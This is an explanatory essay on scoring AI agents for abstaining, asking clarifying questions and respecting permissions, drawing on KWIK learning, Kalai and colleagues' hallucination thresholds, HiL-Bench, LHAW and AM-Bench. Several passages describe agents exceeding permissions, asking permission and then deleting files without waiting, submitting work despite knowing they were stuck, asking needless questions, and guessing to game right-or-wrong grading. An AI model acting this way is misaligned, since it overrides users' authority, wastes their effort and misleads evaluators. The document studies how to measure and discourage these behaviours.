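Evaluators can limit which discoveries count and record violations separately, as Safety Gym does with unsafe steps. Suppose an agent can reach ten of an environment's 50 checkpoints only by exceeding its permissions. An agent that stays within its permissions can score at most 80 per cent, while one that ignores them can score 100. If the evaluator removes those ten checkpoints from the score and counts violations separately, both agents can score 100 per cent, and the second agent's ten violations are still recorded. A quiz can also give an agent credit for what it learned about an action from a manual, without trying it.

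Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring and restricted environments for agents that explore, with human oversight when the stakes are high. These safeguards may lower an agent's coverage score if the list used to measure coverage includes things the agent has no permission to examine. The evaluator should then remove those things from the list so that the agent isn't penalised for respecting its limits.

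## Giving credit for "I don't know" and for asking first

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, an agent that never moved could score close to 100 per cent by saying it didn't know. A score that gives credit for abstaining has to avoid rewarding such an agent. It can forbid mistakes and count each abstention against the agent, or it can give no points for abstaining and deduct points for wrong answers.

### Never wrong, but free to abstain

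*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework called KWIK, in which the learner receives an input at each step and must either predict the output $y$ or abstain. A run fails if any prediction $\hat y$ violates $|\hat y - y| \leq \varepsilon$, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$. When the learner abstains, it sees the correct output, possibly with noise. Its score is the largest number of abstentions it may need in a run, and lower is better.

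In their example, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will fight but doesn't know who the two are. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner predicts only when every pair she hasn't ruled out would lead to the same outcome. Otherwise she abstains, sees what happens and rules out at least one pair, so she abstains at most 89 times.

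Knowing what it doesn't know can also make an agent explore. In another example, an agent travels repeatedly between two points by one of three routes, whose costs depend on three unknown weights. It tries the middle route, which costs 13. A method that fits plausible weights to this experience estimates that each of the other routes costs 14, so it always takes the middle one. A KWIK learner works out that the bottom route must cost 14, but it has no data about one type of road on the top route. It provisionally assumes that this road costs nothing, tries the top route and finds that it costs 12.

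That optimism is safe because the agent loses only a few points, once, by taking a bad route. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the same assumption could lead the agent into a trap. An agent using KWIK can recognize when it doesn't know something, but the designer still has to decide whether it should then experiment, ask or hold back.

### What one permitted mistake saves

Never being wrong can require many abstentions. Suppose one of 1,024 codes opens a lock, and the learner must predict for each code whether it will work. A learner that predicts "no" until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows the code. A KWIK learner may have to abstain 1,023 times, because any code it hasn't seen might be the right one.

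Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, therefore allow the learner $k$ mistakes. If it starts with $|H|$ hypotheses, one of which is correct, it needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

abstentions. With a million hypotheses and one permitted mistake, the learner follows the majority whenever fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree, and otherwise abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so it can happen at most 1,000 times. A mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses, which the learner can sort out with fewer than 1,000 further abstentions. The total is at most 2,000, and adjusting the cut-off along the way reduces it to about 1,414.

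| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed, a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The best row depends on how bad a mistake is. If one mistake is as bad as ten abstentions, allowing five mistakes gives the lowest worst-case total in the table, equivalent to 110 abstentions. If one mistake is as bad as 10,000 abstentions, allowing only one is best. Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013), in *Learning Disjunctions*, later found a nearly optimal trade-off for one common type of rule.

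These guarantees also assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. If a third regular sometimes starts fights, the bar owner may rule out every pair but one and then confidently make wrong predictions. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes this assumption.

### Why right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing

Language models often make plausible but false statements, called *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that these persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore always scores 0, while even a wild guess might score 1, so the best policy is always to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and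 one gives partial credit.

Training can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers, so a model that learns from their ratings may earn more reward for making up a fluent answer than for admitting it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still scores 1 and abstaining 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

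$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and answering pays only above 75 per cent confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets four of them right.

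| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −260 |

B's guesses are right 10 per cent of the time, so A ranks first at any threshold above 0.1. A model that answers nothing scores 0 at every threshold. That is higher than B's score at a threshold of 0.75 but never higher than A's, so the rule doesn't reward abstaining in itself.

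### Who chooses the threshold?

The ranking of two models can depend on the threshold that the test's designer chose. Suppose model C gets 80 questions right and 20 wrong, while model D gets 70 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 25. C ranks first if the threshold is below 0.4, and D ranks first if it is above 0.4.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds may be arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does in real use, but that harm varies too much between applications and users. They therefore propose stating the threshold in the instructions, and point out that students, too, would complain about a test with a secret penalty. If the threshold is stated, a model that can judge its own confidence could answer as freely as C at a low threshold and as carefully as D at a high one, and so rank first at both.

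A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. Kalai and colleagues call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations, and recommend making open-rubric versions of existing benchmarks instead of adding new hallucination tests. An evaluator can give a model the same questions at several thresholds and check that it makes fewer errors as the penalty rises. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 90 per cent of the answers it does give should be right.

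The rule still penalizes all errors in a test equally, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong dose of medicine. It also doesn't cover ambiguous questions, where the best response is often to ask what the user meant.

### When a question is worth its price

For an agent that acts, the evaluator can put a price on each question instead of a fixed score on abstaining. Suppose the agent's preferred action is right with probability $p$, a wrong action would lose $\ell$ points compared with the right one, and a question costs $c$ points and reveals the right action. Asking is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its price:

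$$(1-p)\,\ell > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{\ell}$$

Suppose asking a question loses the agent 2 points, and the agent is 90 per cent sure what the user wants. If a mistake would delete files worth 100 points, the expected loss from acting is 10 points, so the agent should ask. If a mistake would only give a chart the wrong title and lose 5 points, the expected loss is 0.5 points, so the agent should go ahead. The agent needs to be at least 98 per cent sure to act without asking in the first case, and at least 60 per cent sure in the second.

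The threshold rule for answers is a special case of the formula. Under that rule, abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores $1/(1-t)$ points less. Substituting $c = 1$ and $\ell = 1/(1-t)$ into the formula gives the threshold $t$.

If a question has only a probability $a$ of getting a useful reply, the expected saving falls to $a(1-p)\ell$. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which an agent asks only when it expects the answer to clarify the user's goal and improve its use of software tools.

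Requests for permission need separate treatment because the formula accounts only for the agent's uncertainty. An agent that is certain a payment is correct has $p = 1$ and gains nothing by asking, but the user may not have authorised it to spend money. The evaluator can include unauthorised actions in the loss, or limit them as Safety Gym does with unsafe steps.

### Can agents tell what is missing?

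In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test whether agents ask questions when they need to. The researchers took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, and had people remove, make vague or contradict three to five pieces of essential information in each. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without saying how quick a stop must be. The agent can question a simulated human, which is a language model with a list of the missing facts. If a question targets one of those facts, the model replies with it. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

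Trinh and colleagues score the questions by combining *precision*, the share of questions that were relevant, with *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent resolved. Their *Ask-F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80 per cent recall but 8 per cent precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5 per cent.

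In the results, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Database tasks passed | Ask-F1 | Software tasks passed | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3% | 57.5% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 44.5% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.3% | 32.1% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.3% | 22.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

With complete information, the same models passed 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks and 67 to 85 per cent of the software tasks. They could do most of the tasks, but usually didn't find out what they needed to know.

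On database tasks, the models ranked in the same order on both scores. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most but had the lowest Ask-F1, because only 26 per cent of its questions were relevant. It passed about 14 tasks to Gemini's eight, so its lead may be partly luck.

Ask-F1 can also give two agents the same score when only one of them can complete the task. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks a single relevant question and stops, so its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 25 per cent. Another asks 16 questions and resolves all four gaps, so its precision is 25 per cent and its recall is 100 per cent. Both have an Ask-F1 of 40 per cent, but only the second can complete the task. The second agent is better if completing the task is worth the 15 extra questions, but Ask-F1 does not weigh one against the other.

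Asking good questions also depended on exploring first. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and ask questions, but not look at the databases or other files, its recall fell from 61 to 11 per cent. It couldn't ask which of several columns to use before it had seen them.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Each relevant question earned 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and the agent received up to 1 more point for the share of gaps it resolved. Precision, recall and task success all improved on tasks the model had not trained on. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. With only 30 test tasks in each domain, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result shows that scoring questions can change behaviour. The training reward penalises bad questions only lightly.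 In a task with four gaps, resolving one earns 0.55 points, so an agent can ask five irrelevant questions for every useful one and still have a positive score.

### Too many questions

Every task in HiL-Bench has something missing, so it doesn't test whether agents ask needlessly about complete tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) counts such questions as errors. It treats asking as a prediction that the task is incomplete and calculates precision and recall over tasks.

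Combining precision and recall in an F1 score can still favour an agent that always asks. If 50 of 100 tasks are incomplete, an agent that asks about every task has a precision of 50 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 67 per cent. A more selective agent that asks about 27 of the incomplete tasks and eight of the complete ones has an F1 score of only 64 per cent, although it makes the right decision on 69 tasks, compared with 50 for the agent that always asks. The study also reports accuracy, which would rank the selective agent higher.

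In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of asking questions. They removed information from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, including some where an agent could work out what was missing. They then tested five models on these versions, with and without a simulated user to consult.

Letting the models ask questions changed which one came first. On 100 incomplete software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 passed 69 per cent when neither could ask. When they could ask a user, GPT-5.2 rose to 91 per cent and Sonnet stayed at 79. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of its attempts and Sonnet in 11 per cent. Over all three attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 asked about 250 more questions than Sonnet and passed 12 more of the 100 tasks. It therefore ranks first only if a completed task is worth more than about 21 questions.

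On another set of tasks, both models gained 32 percentage points by asking, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480 questions and Sonnet asked 186. Pu and colleagues calculate the gain per question to show this difference. Using that ratio as the final score would discourage some useful questions. If a first question adds 10 points, a second adds 4, and each carries a 1-point penalty, the agent should ask both, for a net gain of 12 instead of 9. But its gain per question, before penalties, would fall from 10 to 7.

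They also tested whether Sonnet would ask less if they told it that the user's time was valuable.

| What Sonnet 4.5 was told | Questions asked | Gain in partial-completion score |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The number of questions more than doubled from the first row to the last, so stated costs can change behaviour, as Kalai and colleagues hope. But the notes also told Sonnet directly when to ask and when to make an assumption, so the change may show that it follows instructions rather than that it can weigh costs. The additional questions also became less useful. The increase from 124 to 186 added about one point for every nine extra questions, and the increase from 186 to 266 added one for every 35.

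Needless questions can also harm the agent's work. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 incomplete software tasks, warns that they waste the user's effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information, which offsets what the agent learns by asking.

### Shifting the work to people

An agent can improve its score by handing difficult decisions to the user. In the extreme case, it asks about every step and the user makes every decision. Simulated users make asking so often look better than it is, because they reply immediately and never tire of questions.

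Pu and colleagues list three ways that questions would burden a real person: the interruption, the wait while work stops, and a loss of trust if the agent asks too many. They leave quantifying these burdens to future work, but their size can determine whether a question is worth asking. Suppose a mistake would take an hour to fix and the agent is 90 per cent sure, so the expected loss from not asking is six minutes. A question that takes two minutes to answer is worth asking, but not if the user needs another ten minutes to resume their work.

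HiL-Bench limits the problem by leaving out only facts that the agent could not have found or guessed by itself. If the agent asks about anything else, it gets no help and its precision falls. Outside a benchmark, nobody has a list of these missing facts, so an evaluator would have to check whether the agent could have looked up the answer.

### Caution performed for the score

An agent that gets credit for asking questions may learn to ask them just for show, and how easily it can do so depends on what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts any explicit request for information, approval or permission that the task needs, even if the agent asks "May I delete these files?" and deletes them without waiting for an answer. It doesn't count stopping without asking.

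*AM-Bench* also estimates how the agent would have done if its question had been answered, by substituting the agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This is a reasonable way to avoid simulating a user, but it assumes that the question would have elicited all the missing information, so a vague question gets as much credit as a precise one.

Ask-F1 may also reward repetition, because its published formula doesn't exclude rewordings of a question that the simulated human has already answered. If an agent asks four questions and only one is relevant, resolving one of four gaps, its Ask-F1 is 25 per cent. If it then rewords the relevant question 12 times, its precision rises to 81 per cent and its Ask-F1 to 38 per cent, although it has learned nothing new. The training reward avoids this problem by deducting points for repeats.

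A better test is whether the answer helped. For agents that search for information, *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) reports how often a question was the right one and how often it was both right and followed by progress. An agent that asks good questions but ignores the answers does well only on the first measure. Both measures cover only the times the agent asked, so they don't penalise an agent that should have asked but didn't.

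Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use the value of the user's reply as a training reward. They found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their method compares the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer with and without the user's reply. If the reply raises this probability from 10 to 80 per cent, the question has provided 3 bits of relevant information. A second reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, so that the agent also learns when not to ask.

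Expressing doubt is not enough either. Trinh and colleagues examined failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 departed from the task's requirements. In 45 per cent of them, the model recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A score that gave credit for admitting uncertainty would have rewarded the model for noticing a problem and doing nothing about it.

### Is separate credit redundant?

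If an evaluation counts every loss and deducts a penalty $c$ for every question, an agent that maximises the total already asks exactly when it should. Extra credit for caution then makes its decisions worse. With a bonus $b$ for each question, the agent asks whenever $(1-p)\ell + b$ exceeds $c$, so if $b$ is larger than $c$, it asks even when it is certain of the answer.

This objection does not apply to the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues, because it gives no bonus for abstaining. It deducts points for errors that ordinary accuracy does not penalize. Kalai and colleagues agree that scoring a model exactly as its users would want would be statistically ideal, and they offer stated thresholds as a practical substitute.

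Trinh and colleagues defend separate credit by arguing that, without it, a lucky guess scores the same as a careful question. This is true of a single task, but luck evens out over many. An agent that guesses correctly one time in ten will pass far fewer tasks than one that asks, as long as the test includes enough tasks where guessing usually fails.

The case for giving points for individual questions is stronger for training. An agent passes a HiL-Bench task only if it resolves every gap, so an agent that learns to resolve three out of four still fails and gets no reward for the improvement. Points for individual questions let it learn in smaller steps.

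Separate measures are also useful when the harm is rare. Suppose two agents clean up old files, and one checks with the owner before deleting anything important while the other doesn't. If the second has a 1 per cent chance per task of destroying something valuable, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without doing so. It would then outscore the first agent by whatever reward the first lost by asking questions, even if the penalty for damage were set correctly. An evaluator who also recorded whether each agent checked before deleting important files could tell them apart after a few tasks.
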